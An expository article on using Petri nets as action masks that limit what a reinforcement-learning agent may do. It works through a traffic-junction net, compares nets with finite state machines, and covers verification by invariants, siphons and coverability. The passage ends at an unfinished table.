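# Petri nets as limits on what a reinforcement-learning agent may do

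## Reinforcement-learning agents, permitted actions and Petri nets

A Petri net is a diagram of a process with exact rules for running it. It has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as bars or boxes. The positions of tokens in the places determine which transitions may happen next. Engineers use Petri nets to describe production lines, office procedures and computer networks. Some researchers also run them alongside reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn how to act by trial and error. The agent then picks only from the actions that the process allows at that moment. For example, a traffic-light controller can experiment with how long each light stays green, while the net prevents it from giving green to two crossing streams of cars at the same time.

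### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning divides the world into the agent, which makes decisions, and the environment, which is everything those decisions affect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard cycle, which repeats in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent observes the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and the agent receives a number, the reward, which is high if the step served the designer's purpose and negative if it was a mistake.

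The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. Training aims to change the policy so that it collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Researchers measure this by the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner.

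Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Under a rule such as "no deployment without prior approval", however, whether the agent may deploy depends on a past event. A policy can depend on that approval only if someone has included it in the state.

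The agent is not given the probabilities or the rewards beforehand, so it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Early in training this can mean acting at random, as the traffic-light agent described below did for its first 200,000 steps.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists shaping the reward to penalize unsafe actions among the common approaches to safe reinforcement learning. The drawback is that the agent begins to avoid an unsafe action only after taking it and being penalized. One penalty is rarely enough, because the agent keeps meeting states that differ a little from the one where it was penalized.

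Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, counted how often agents fail during training. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot hand learns to turn a pen to a given angle, and dropping the pen is a failure. Their main comparison covers eight training methods, all designed to limit failures. With the best method, the hand still dropped the pen about 4,600 times on average during training, and with the worst, about 9,100 times. Dropping a simulated pen does no harm, but nobody would accept that many failures at a real road junction.

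The size of the penalty also matters. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested a low and a high penalty on two simulated vehicles whose tasks conflict with their safety limits. The first vehicle had to follow a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side of a lane's centre, while the safety limit was 1.8 metres. Raising the penalty increased the share of test episodes in which the trained agents respected their limits from 1.8% to 100%, but it roughly doubled their sideways tracking error, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. The second vehicle was a drone following a loop too tall to fit under its ceiling. The higher penalty raised its share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9% and made tracking slightly worse.

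That is a decent result for high penalties, and the worst breach of the ceiling was only four millimetres. But the percentages describe trained agents, so they leave out violations during training. A penalty also gives no formal guarantee about the resulting policy. Yun and colleagues propose a controller that passes each action through a hard constraint derived from a known model of the vehicle's motion. It matched the 0.53 metres achieved with the low penalty and had no unsafe episodes.

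Penalties can also make an agent too cautious. In an experiment by Mani and colleagues, an agent had to cross an island in a small grid world and reach a goal without stepping into the water. Early penalties lowered the agent's value estimates for every square, including the harmless ones. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ran out of time, avoiding the water but never reaching the goal. A second agent, which also received its distance to the nearest water, explored much more of the island and learned the task.

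In both studies, the agent that did well had information that trial and error alone had not supplied. Alshiekh and colleagues make the general point that an agent can explore without ever visiting an undesirable state only if it has outside knowledge. A mask can supply this knowledge. It is a list of the currently allowed actions, which a program applies before the agent chooses. Any action not on the list has probability zero, so the agent never has to try it to learn that it is forbidden.

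Someone still has to work out which actions belong on the list at each moment. A fixed table is enough if the list depends only on current sensor readings. If it depends on what has already happened, the program has to keep track of past steps, so it needs a process model, an explicit description of which steps may follow which.

### Where the nets come from

The German computer scientist Carl Adam Petri introduced Petri nets in his 1962 doctoral dissertation, though he may have thought of them as early as 1939, as a notation for chemical processes. They suit processes in which several activities run at once and sometimes have to wait for each other. Unlike most other notations businesses use to draw a process step by step, a Petri net has an exact mathematical meaning, so a computer can run it and a person can prove things about it.

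Many organisations already have process models, which they made for planning and audits, usually without a learning agent in mind. A firm writes down how an order travels from request to invoice, and a factory records the order in which a part must pass through its machines. Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024), in *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, base their practical case on the wide use of standardised process models, which may well contain the outside knowledge that an agent lacks.

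*Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a Petri net of the factory to determine which steps each of several agents may schedule next. A mask gives every other step probability zero, and an agent with no feasible step waits.

The head start is easy to overrate, though. Someone still has to translate a company handbook's flowchart into a Petri net, and the flowchart may leave out exceptions that everyone on the shop floor knows.

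### Places, transitions and the firing rule

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, define a net as having a finite set P of places, a finite set T of transitions, and arcs between them. Each arc runs either from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place, and has a positive whole number as its weight. Pre(p,t) is the weight of the arc from place p to transition t, and Post(p,t) is the weight of the arc from t to p. A zero means that there is no such arc.

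A marking M gives the number of tokens M(p) in each place p and is the complete state of the net at one moment. The net starts from an initial marking M₀.

A transition t is enabled at the marking M if every place holds at least as many tokens as t needs from it:

M(p) ≥ Pre(p,t) for every place p.

An enabled transition may fire. Firing removes Pre(p,t) tokens from each place p and adds Post(p,t) tokens to it, all in one indivisible step. The new marking is therefore

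M′ = M + C(·,t), where C = Post − Pre.

The net's incidence matrix C has one row for each place and one column for each transition, and C(·,t) is the column for transition t. Each entry in that column is the change in one place's token count when t fires. A marking is reachable if some sequence of firings produces it from M₀.

Arc weights greater than 1 are useful when a step needs several of the same item. If a workstation fastens each panel with two screws, the arc from the screw bin to the transition "fasten" has weight 2, and the arc from the stack of panels has weight 1. If the bin holds only one screw, the transition is not enabled, however many panels are waiting.

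The matrix C omits some of the information in the net. If a step needs a machine to be on and leaves it on, the transition takes a token from the place "machine on" and puts it back. The two arcs cancel to zero in C, but the transition cannot fire without that token. A program that decides which actions to allow must therefore check Pre, and it needs C only to update the marking afterwards.

Under the firing rule, an enabled transition may fire, but the Petri net does not determine which of several enabled transitions fires, or whether any of them does. Sachweh and colleagues point out that an outside control mechanism can make that decision, and they use a reinforcement-learning agent to do so. Gu and Zhu use a language model instead and have some of the tokens represent human approvals, so that each approval permits one software deployment and is then used up.

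### A traffic junction as a Petri net

Sachweh and colleagues tested their method on a junction small enough to run by hand. Four roads meet there, each with one lane for left turns and one for going straight or turning right. The eight lanes form four groups, and all the lanes in a group get green together. The group labels appear to be compass directions. If so, *wnes* covers the left turns from west to north and from east to south, *swne* covers the left turns from south to west and from north to east, and *sn* and *we* cover the north–south and west–east traffic in the other lanes.

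Each group has a Red place and a Green place, and a single token lies in whichever one matches the group's light. A ninth place, Safe, belongs to all four groups and starts with one token. The net has eight transitions, two for each group:

- RtoG turns the group green. It takes one token from the group's Red place and one from Safe, and it puts one token in the group's Green place.
- GtoR turns the group red. It takes the token from the Green place, and it puts one token back in the Red place and one back in Safe.

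All arcs have weight 1. Every light starts red, so each Red place holds a token, each Green place is empty, and Safe holds its one token. In this marking, all four RtoG transitions are enabled, but none of the GtoR transitions are, because the Green places are empty.

The north–south group now goes first. The table gives the marking before RtoG(*sn*) fires, after it fires, and after GtoR(*sn*) fires. The two columns of changes are the columns of C for these transitions.

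| Place | M₀ | RtoG(*sn*) | M₁ | GtoR(*sn*) | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red *wnes* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red *swne* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red *sn* | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Red *we* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green *wnes* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green *swne* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green *sn* | 0 | +1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Green *we* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

In M₁ all four RtoG transitions are disabled. The *sn* group has no red token because its light is already green. The other three groups still have their red tokens, but their RtoG transitions also require a token from Safe, which is empty. The west–east light therefore cannot turn green, even though its own state has not changed. The only transition that can fire is GtoR(*sn*).

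When it does, the token returns to Safe and M₂ is the same marking as M₀. GtoR(*sn*) is disabled again, and any of the four groups may go next. Switching the junction from north–south to west–east traffic takes two firings, and all the lights are red in between.

Without the place Safe, the net would accurately model four separate traffic lights but would be useless as a limit. RtoG(*we*) would still be enabled in M₁, and firing it would turn two crossing groups green at once. A short calculation on C proves that, with Safe included, no sequence of firings leads to a marking with two groups on green.

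The agent has nine actions, which are the eight transitions and a ninth that leaves the lights as they are. In M₀ a mask taken from the net allows five of them. In M₁ it allows two, ending the green phase or letting it continue. To choose among the allowed actions, the agent receives 16 numbers, which are the number of cars and the longest wait in each of the eight lanes. The net contains none of these numbers and does not determine which group most needs the next green, so the agent has to learn this. The agent does not seem to learn the rule about crossing traffic by itself. Sachweh and colleagues trained agents with no penalty for breaking the rule, and at the end of training more than a third of their choices, on average, were still forbidden.

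### State machines and safety properties

Engineers often start with a finite state machine to keep track of a process. At any time, the machine is in exactly one of finitely many listed states, and it moves from one to another when an event occurs. Murphy shows that a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions can take this form, and he draws one with three states and two actions as a graph. For the junction, "all lights red" would be one state and "only *sn* green" another. The net's state is the whole pattern of tokens over nine places, so the net doesn't need a list of states. Sachweh and colleagues treat finite state machines as special cases of Petri nets.

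The junction rule, that two groups must never be green together, is a safety property. Alshiekh and colleagues paraphrase the idea as "something bad should never happen". More exactly, a requirement is a safety property if every run of the system that breaks it does so by some finite point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. One example is the requirement that the level in a water tank never fall below one litre. A safety property can also involve timing, such as the requirement that a valve, once open, stay open for at least three seconds.

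No finite record can prove a violation of the requirement that every waiting car eventually gets a green light, because however long a car has waited, the light might still change at the next step. With a deadline of, say, two minutes, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a two-minute record is enough to show whether it was met. The junction net enforces neither version. An agent can keep the north–south light green for an hour without breaking any rule of the net, and only the reward discourages it from doing so.

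Shields and supervisors can also limit an agent. Engineers compute a shield in advance from a safety property and an abstraction of the environment, which is a coarse finite model that covers all of the real environment's behavior relevant to that property. The shield either masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replaces them afterwards. A supervisor is a rule that disables some of a net's enabled transitions so that the net cannot reach a forbidden marking. In Gu and Zhu's definition, a supervisor may never disable an uncontrollable transition, such as the failure of a software tool or a human's refusal to approve.

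## Finite state machines as a special case of Petri nets

Sachweh and colleagues treat finite state machines as special cases of Petri nets, which is correct for nets with a single token. They also claim that a net, which can hold tokens in many places at once, can model "an exponentially larger state space". This is true for many processes, but not for the junction on which they tested their method.

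### Nets with a single token

In a state-machine net, every arc has weight 1, and every transition has exactly one input place and one output place. Murata's *Petri Nets* (1989) gives the example of a vending machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins, holds up to 20 cents and sells candy bars for 15 or 20 cents. Its net has places for 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 cents, and it starts with one token in the place for 0. Each coin moves the token to the place for a higher amount, and buying a bar moves it back to 0.

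Every firing in such a net moves one token from one place to another, so the number of tokens never changes. If there is only one token, its position is the state, and the net is a finite state machine. With two tokens, the same diagram would describe two vending machines at once and would have 15 reachable markings instead of five.

A state diagram can also be converted into a net. In *Petri Nets* (1977), Peterson does this by making each state a place and each arrow a transition. Several arrows may stand for the same event, though. For example, inserting 5 cents is possible when the total is 0, 5, 10 or 15 cents, so it has four arrows and becomes four transitions. Whoever connects the net to the real machine has to label all four with the same event.

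Many nets are not state-machine nets, but a finite state machine can still reproduce the behavior of any that are bounded. A net is bounded if, for some number k, no place holds more than k tokens in any reachable marking. Gu and Zhu note that a net is bounded exactly when it has finitely many reachable markings. The reachability graph of a bounded net, which has a state for each reachable marking and an arrow for each possible firing, is therefore a finite state machine that allows the same sequences of steps as the net.

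A finite state machine can therefore impose any limit that a bounded net places on an agent, though the net and the machine may differ enormously in size.

### How the number of states grows

Suppose a workshop has n machines, each either on or off, and an operator may switch any of them at any time. A Petri net for this workshop needs two places for each machine, "on" and "off", and two transitions that move a token between them. A single state machine needs a separate state for every combination of on and off, which makes 2ⁿ states. Each state has n arrows leaving it, because any of the n machines may be switched next.

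| Two-state parts | Places in the net | Transitions in the net | States in one machine | Arrows in one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

An eleventh machine adds two places to the net but doubles the number of states. The net for ten machines still has all 1,024 reachable markings, but it is smaller than the equivalent single state machine because it can run without listing them. A proof that has to visit every marking can still take a lot of computation.

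The growth depends on the parts being free to combine. If the workshop's fuse allowed only one machine to run at a time, the number of states would fall from 1,024 to 11: one with everything off and one for each machine running alone.

Nets can also save space when several users of a resource are interchangeable. Murata describes k computer processes that share a memory. Any number may read at once, but a process may write only while no other process is reading or writing. The net has a place with k access tokens. A reader takes one token and a writer takes all k, and each returns its tokens when it finishes. The net has four places and four transitions for any k. The corresponding state machine has k + 2 states, one for each number of readers from 0 to k and one for a single writer. Going from 10 processes to 1,000 increases the machine from 12 states to 1,002, but changes only the initial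 token counts and two arc weights in the net.

### Counting the junction's markings

Without the place Safe, the junction's four pairs of Red and Green places would be independent two-state machines, with 2⁴ = 16 reachable markings between them. Safe reduces these to five, one with all the lights red and four with a single group green.

A state machine for the junction therefore needs five states and eight arrows, plus a loop at each state for the action that leaves the lights unchanged. The net has nine places and eight transitions, so the state machine is smaller in this case.

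The Petri net becomes a finite state machine when its four Red places are removed. They are redundant because Safe holds a token only when all the lights are red, and all four Red places then hold tokens too. A Red place therefore never blocks a transition that Safe would allow. In the remaining net, RtoG moves a token from Safe to a Green place, and GtoR moves it back. Each transition has one input place and one output place, and the net holds a single token, so each place corresponds to a state of the machine, with Safe as the state "all lights red".

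The experiment is a fair test of whether an agent can learn under a mask taken from a net, but it doesn't show any advantage over a state machine, because a five-state table would have produced exactly the same masks. Ten such junctions under one controller would be a better test of that advantage. A single state machine for them would need 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 states, while ten copies of the original net have 90 places.

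### A rule that needs unlimited counting

An unbounded net can enforce some rules that no finite state machine can, however large. One such rule is that the number of software deployments must never exceed the number of approvals. A net can enforce it with one extra place for unused approvals, which Gu and Zhu call a monitor place. Each approval adds a token to this place, and each deployment removes one. Without a limit on the number of approvals, the net has infinitely many reachable markings.

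No finite state machine can do the same. To enforce the rule properly, the machine must refuse every deployment that has no approval left and allow every deployment that has one. Without the second requirement, a machine that refused all deployments would pass. Suppose a machine with N states meets both requirements and its next state depends only on its current state and the latest event.

1. Feed it 0 approvals, then 1 approval, and so on up to N approvals, starting from the initial state each time. That makes N + 1 runs.
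2. The machine has only N states, so at least two of these runs must end in the same state. Call their numbers of approvals i and j, with i smaller than j.
3. After j approvals, the machine must allow j deployments in a row.
4. After i approvals it is in the same state, so it must allow j deployments there too. But j is greater than i, so this breaks the rule.

The argument works for every N, so adding states does not help. Peterson gives a similar example, a net with four places that generates the sequences of m copies of *a*, one *c* and n copies of *b*, where n is at most m. If *a* is an approval, *b* is a deployment and *c* closes the round of approvals, this is the same rule with all the approvals given before any deployment. Peterson also notes that labelled nets can generate every set of sequences that a finite state machine can, so they are strictly more expressive than finite state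 machines.

This may matter little in practice, because a state machine with 101 states can track up to 100 unspent approvals, and few software teams will ever have that many. If a manager gave one more, which the machine cannot prevent, it would have to stay at 100. That is safe, but the machine would later refuse a deployment that somebody had approved. An ordinary integer variable could also count the approvals, up to several billion. With a Petri net, the designer does not have to choose a limit, and a single proof covers every number of approvals.

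Plain nets are also limited, because they cannot test whether a place is empty. A transition is enabled when each input place holds at least a certain number of tokens, so extra tokens can never disable it. In Murata's example, two consumers each have their own buffer of items, and consumer B may take an item from its buffer only when consumer A's buffer is empty. Murata cites a proof that no plain net can model this rule when the buffers have no size limit. The same problem would arise with a rule that lets an agent install routine updates only when no urgent repairs are waiting.

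One solution is an inhibitor arc, which allows a transition to fire only if a certain place is empty. This makes nets as powerful as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. However, as Peterson explains, many questions about such nets become undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly for every net.

If the place can never hold more than K tokens, a plain net can test whether it is empty. The designer adds a complementary place that always holds K minus the number of tokens in the original. The original is empty exactly when the complementary place holds K tokens, so a transition can check for emptiness by taking K tokens from the complementary place and putting them back. In the junction, each Red place is the complement of its Green place, with K = 1.

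### Independent steps and their orderings

Murata defines two transitions as concurrent if neither depends on the other, so that they may fire in either order or at the same time. Two transitions are in conflict if either may fire but not both. In a state-machine net with one token, all the enabled transitions need that token, so any two of them are in conflict. Such a net can describe choices but not independent activities.

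The operator of the ten-machine workshop can switch every machine on once in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, called interleavings. They all lead to the same final marking, and together they pass through all 1,024 states. The net shows directly that the order is irrelevant, because the ten switching transitions share no places. Peterson warns that writing such a run as a sequence wrongly suggests that the events had to happen in that order.

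An unfolding is a loop-free net built from the original so that it can be analysed without going through all these interleavings. The construction begins with the initial tokens. Whenever some of the tokens produced so far could together enable a transition, it adds a new copy of that transition, called an event, and new copies of its output places. Each event has its own history of the earlier events it depended on, and independent events remain unordered. *Goal-Driven Unfolding of Petri Nets* (2016) calls a possible combination of events a configuration. Each configuration represents all the firing sequences that differ only in the order of concurrent transitions.

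Ten switching-on events are enough to represent all 1,024 markings of the workshop. Each subset of these events is a configuration that leads to the marking in which exactly the corresponding machines are on.

If a net can repeat itself, its unfolding is infinite, but for a bounded net a finite initial part contains every reachable marking. *Attractor Basins in Concurrent Systems* (2024) names two programs that compute this part, Ecofolder and Mole. In *An Improvement of McMillan's Unfolding Algorithm*, Esparza, Römer and Vogler showed that Kenneth McMillan's original method could produce a result exponentially larger than necessary, and they corrected this. The size of the finite part depends on the order in which the program compares configurations. According to *Avoid One's Doom* (2022), some orders can make it larger than the reachability graph, at least for nets with no more than one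 token per place. With a suitable total order, the number of events, not counting those where the construction stops, never exceeds the size of the graph.

A reinforcement-learning agent that takes one action per step gets little of this benefit while it is running. It produces one sequence of actions, and the mask depends only on the current marking, so the millions of other orders never come up. Concurrency mostly helps the people who write and check the net if nothing else moves the tokens, as at the junction, where only the agent changes the lights.

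Concurrency matters more when other processes run alongside the agent. Peterson models a computer that takes jobs from an input list, processes them and puts them on an output list. New jobs may arrive at any time, including while the processor is busy, but starting a job requires both a waiting job and an idle processor. Processing takes time, so Peterson uses one transition for its start and another for its end, and other events can happen between them. If an agent decides when to start jobs, arrivals still add tokens to the input list without affecting the rest of the net, and a second identical processor can be modeled by adding one token to the place "idle".

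The same applies to several agents sharing a net, as in the factory scheduler described earlier. If two agents choose transitions with no input place in common, firing one cannot disable the other, and the program can fire them in either order. If both transitions need the same token, such as the only free machine, the program needs a rule for deciding which agent gets it.

### Networks of small automata

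So far this section has compared Petri nets with one large state machine that lists every combination. That is a rather weak comparison, because engineers can also run several small machines side by side. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano et al., 2019) does this with a learning agent. Each safety rule has its own monitor, a state machine with four or five states, and another program switches the monitors on and off depending on the agent's situation. The active monitors check each action before the environment carries it out, and can replace it with a safe one.

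Mallozzi and colleagues tested the method in 150 randomly generated grid worlds, with ten training runs in each world using the monitors and ten without them. The monitors blocked every violation, and the agent learned up to 55% faster. However, the monitors also penalized the agent for attempted violations, and the researchers attribute the faster learning to these changes in the reward.

The program only has to store the current state of each monitor, so the number of possible combinations hardly matters. The workshop could likewise use ten two-state machines and store the current state of each.

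Small automata can also coordinate by taking certain steps together. The original junction net can be read as a network of such automata without changing its places or transitions. Each pair of Red and Green places is a two-state machine, and Safe forms a five-state machine with the four Green places. RtoG(*sn*) is a single step that the north–south light and the five-state machine must take at the same time.

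Symbolic encodings also avoid long lists, by describing whole sets of states with a formula. If each machine in the workshop has a true-or-false variable, the formula "at most one variable is true" describes the 11 states the fuse allows. Verification programs can calculate with such formulas directly, although some sets of states have no short formula.

For a bounded process made of separate parts, then, a net is not clearly smaller than a well-designed network of automata. The net is more convenient when identical items share a resource, as the readers and writers do, and it can count without limit. Its incidence matrix also allows proofs by simple arithmetic that do not require checking every marking.

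### Recovering a net from a state machine

Sometimes an engineer already has a state machine and wants to know which of its steps are independent. The theory of regions provides a way to build a net from it. A region r assigns a number of tokens r(s) to each state s. It also assigns two numbers to each event e: pre(e), the tokens that e takes, and post(e), the tokens that e adds. For every arrow labelled e from a state s to a state s′, these numbers must satisfy

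r(s) ≥ pre(e) and r(s′) = r(s) − pre(e) + post(e).

This is the firing rule for a single place, so every region can become a place in the new net. A collection of regions gives a net with exactly the behavior of the state machine if the collection meets two conditions. First, any two states must have different numbers of tokens in at least one region. Second, whenever an event e is impossible in a state s, at least one region r must have too few tokens for e, so that r(s) < pre(e).

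For example, suppose an operator can switch on two machines, A and B, once each. The state diagram has four states: neither on, only A on, only B on, and both on. One region has a token as long as A is off, and switching A on removes it. Another region does the same for B. The resulting net has two places and two transitions, and the transitions share no place, which shows that the two steps are concurrent.

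Suppose a fuse prevents both machines from being on at the same time, which removes the fourth state. Another region then has one token in the state "neither on" and none in the other two, and both events take that token. This region becomes a place shared by the two events, which shows that they conflict. For the five-state junction, the same method can recover all nine places of the original net, though Safe and the four Green places are enough.

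The basic theory allows only one transition for each event, so some state machines have no equivalent net. One example is the rule that an agent may deploy a program only if it has tested the program since the last edit. Deployment should be possible after "edit, test" but not after "test, edit". A transition makes the same change to the marking every time it fires, so both sequences lead to the same marking, and the net would have to allow deployment after both or after neither. Using two transitions labelled "edit" solves this, with one for a program that has been tested since the last edit and one for a program that hasn't.

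The theory also requires the complete state machine as input. For the ten-machine workshop, someone would have to list all 1,024 states to get back to a net with 20 places. Anyone who already knows that the machines are independent can draw that net directly.

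## What can be proved about a net before it is used

A proof about a Petri net can be completed before any agent uses the net. It covers every sequence of firings the net allows, including those an untrained agent produces at random, so it does not depend on the agent's policy or reward. Retraining the agent does not invalidate the proof, but adding an arc or an initial token to the net may invalidate it. The proof does not show that the net matches the real junction or office.

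### Properties of a net and what they mean for an agent

The reachability problem is to decide whether a given marking M is reachable from M₀. For an agent, this means deciding whether an exactly described situation, such as "all orders shipped and no machine still reserved", can ever arise.

Coverability is a weaker requirement than reachability. A marking M is coverable if some reachable marking has at least M(p) tokens in every place p. Most forbidden situations can be expressed this way. For example, two crossing green lights are dangerous whatever the other seven places of the junction net contain, so the designer only needs to check whether any reachable marking has tokens in both Green *sn* and Green *we*.

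In a bounded net, the agent can encounter only finitely many markings, and so only finitely many masks. A net is one-safe if no place ever holds more than one token. One-safety suits places that stand for yes-or-no conditions. If the place "light is green" could hold two tokens, the designer would have made a mistake.

A deadlock is a reachable marking in which no transition is enabled. The agent's mask then allows no action, unless its program also offers waiting, in which case the agent waits forever. A deadlock may be harmless, for example when an order is finished and nothing is left to do.

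A transition is live if, from every reachable marking, some sequence of firings leads to a marking that enables it. A net is live if all its transitions are. In a live net, no permitted choice can make an action permanently unavailable to the agent. The agent may still never choose that action. For example, the transition RtoG(*we*) is live at the junction, but an agent that only switches the north–south light will never fire it.

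Quasi-liveness requires only that each transition can fire at least once. If a transition can never fire, the mask will never allow the corresponding action, and the likely cause is a mistake in the drawing.

A net is reversible if M₀ is reachable from every reachable marking. The agent can then always return to the start, at least as far as the net records the agent's situation. A net is not reversible if it counts completed deployments in a place from which no transition removes tokens. In a reversible net, every transition that can fire once is live, because the agent can return to M₀ and repeat the steps that enabled it.

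Many useful nets lack some of these properties. *Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest* describes a yearly comparison of programs that verify Petri nets. In 2023, 63% of the nets had a deadlock, and the programs could confirm only 17% as live. Amat, Amparore and colleagues think the second figure is probably low because many of the nets model processes that have a start and an end, or a setup step that happens only once.

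### Listing the markings

The most direct method is to build the reachability graph:

1. Write down M₀.
2. Pick a marking from the list that has not had its turn, and fire each of its enabled transitions separately.
3. Draw an arrow for each firing, and add any new marking to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every marking on the list has had its turn.

For the junction, the graph has the five markings and eight arrows from the previous section, and the designer can read all the properties from it. No marking has two groups on green, and no place holds two tokens. Every marking enables at least one transition, so there is no deadlock. Every marking leads back to M₀ in at most one step, so the net is reversible. Since all eight transitions also appear on the arrows, the net is live.

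For an unbounded net, the list never ends. Richard Karp and Raymond Miller's coverability tree avoids this by using the symbol ω for "as many tokens as you like". Consider the place for unused approvals from the previous section, to which each approval adds a token and from which each deployment removes one. The tree grows as follows:

1. The root is 0. Only an approval is possible, and it leads to 1.
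2. This marking has at least as many tokens in every place as an earlier one on the same branch, and more in one place. Extra tokens never disable a transition in a plain net, so the same step is possible again and again. The tree therefore has ω here instead of 1.
3. From ω, both an approval and a deployment lead to ω again. These markings already occur on the branch, so the tree ends.

The ω shows that the net is unbounded. The finished tree can also be used to answer every coverability question, but it does not preserve exact token counts. If each approval added two tokens and each deployment removed two, the place could never hold exactly one token, yet the tree would look the same as before. The tree therefore cannot be used to decide reachability in general.

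### The state equation

Some proofs need no list of markings at all. If y(t) is the number of times that transition t fires in a sequence from M₀ to M, then

M = M₀ + C y.

Gu and Zhu call this the state equation. Every reachable marking satisfies it for some vector y of non-negative whole numbers. If no such y exists for a marking M, then M is unreachable.

For the place that holds unused approvals, the equation reads

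unused approvals = approvals − deployments,

if there are none at the start. A place cannot hold a negative number of tokens, so this one line proves that deployments can never exceed approvals, however many there are.

The state equation is necessary but not sufficient for reachability. Suppose a robot has to get a part from a locked cabinet. The transition "unlock" takes the key from the place Hook and puts a token in the place Open. The transition "fetch" takes the token from Open, puts the key back on Hook, and puts a token in the place Part. Someone has walked off with the key, so all three places are empty at the start. Can the robot reach the marking with one token in Part and none elsewhere? If u is the number of times "unlock" fires and f the number of times "fetch" fires, the state equation gives:

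- Hook: 0 = 0 − u + f
- Open: 0 = 0 + u − f
- Part: 1 = 0 + f

No run matches the solution u = f = 1, because "unlock" needs the key, "fetch" needs an open cabinet, and neither can fire. The equation has this solution anyway because it compares only the beginning and end of a run, and so doesn't account for "unlock" needing the key before "fetch" can supply it.

### The junction's invariants

An invariant is a weighted sum of tokens that no firing can change. Gu and Zhu define it as a nonzero vector x of whole-number weights with xᵀC = 0. Multiplying the state equation by xᵀ then removes y and leaves

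xᵀM = xᵀM₀ for every reachable marking M.

To find the junction's invariants, we number its four groups from 1 to 4. RtoGᵢ changes Redᵢ by −1, Greenᵢ by +1 and Safe by −1. GtoRᵢ makes the opposite changes, and neither transition affects the places of other groups.

Take Redᵢ + Greenᵢ. When light i turns green, this sum changes by −1 + 1 = 0, and when it turns red, by +1 − 1 = 0. The sum is 1 at the start, so for each group

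Redᵢ + Greenᵢ = 1.

Each light is therefore always either red or green, and never both.

Now take Safe together with all four Green places. RtoGᵢ removes a token from Safe and adds one to Greenᵢ, and GtoRᵢ does the reverse. This sum also starts at 1, so

Safe + Green₁ + Green₂ + Green₃ + Green₄ = 1.

Token counts are whole numbers and never negative, so at most one Green place can hold a token. Two groups in this net are therefore never green together, whichever transitions the agent chooses and however long it runs.

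Adding all five equations gives

Safe + (Red₁ + … + Red₄) + 2(Green₁ + … + Green₄) = 5.

Every place has a positive weight in this sum. As Gu and Zhu note, such an invariant proves that the net is bounded for any initial marking. The safety rule still depends on the initial marking. If Safe started with two tokens, the second sum would be 2, and two crossing groups could be green at once.

Invariants also scale well. For the ten junctions of the previous section, 50 short equations are enough to prove safety, so the designer doesn't have to list almost ten million markings. The designer can find the equations with ordinary linear algebra and check each one by adding up its weighted changes for each transition.

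Sachweh and colleagues name verification, through techniques such as model checking, as one of three main advantages of Petri nets for reinforcement learning. Their method also requires a verified net, yet they report no verification run. The calculation above is enough for a net this small, but they would have needed to report the verification for a process model with hundreds of places.

### Siphons and traps

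Invariants say little about deadlocks. For these, designers look at two kinds of sets of places.

A siphon is a set of places such that every transition that puts a token into the set also takes one from it, so an empty siphon stays empty. A trap is a set of places such that every transition that takes a token from the set also puts one back, so once a trap holds a token, it will always hold at least one.

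In the cabinet example, Hook and Open form a siphon that is empty at the start. It can never gain a token, so neither transition can ever fire. This rules out the false solution to the state equation.

Suppose all arcs in a net have weight 1 and every transition has an input place. In a deadlock, each transition has at least one empty input place. Any transition that would add a token to one of the empty places must therefore also take a token from one of them, so the empty places form a siphon. This means the net can deadlock only if some siphon can become empty. If every siphon contains a trap that has a token at the start, the net cannot deadlock.

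Suppose two robots share one drill and one clamp, and each needs both tools for its job. Robot A takes the drill first, robot B takes the clamp first, and each returns both tools at the end. If A takes the drill and B takes the clamp, neither can continue. The net permits both steps, so a mask taken from it would not prevent this deadlock.

The siphon in this net has four places: "drill free", "clamp free", "A working" and "B working". All four are empty in the deadlock. If B is made to take the drill first, as A does, then "clamp free", "A working" and "B working" form a trap that holds one token from the start, so the siphon can never become empty. The other siphons of the revised net also contain traps with tokens, so the deadlock can no longer occur.

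At the junction, the smallest siphons are the four pairs of Red and Green places and the set containing Safe and the four Green places. All five are also traps, and each has a token at the start, which proves, without listing any markings, that the net cannot deadlock. However, the number of siphons can grow exponentially with the size of the net.

### Checking formulas of temporal logic

Designers can also check requirements that are specific to one process. They write each requirement as a formula in temporal logic, and a program called a model checker determines whether the net satisfies it.

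Computation tree logic (CTL) describes what can happen from a marking. The formula AG *p* means that *p* holds in every marking reachable from the present one, and EF *p* means that it holds in at least one. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. G *p* means that *p* always holds from now on, and F *p* means that it holds now or at some later point. The junction shows the difference:

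| Requirement | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
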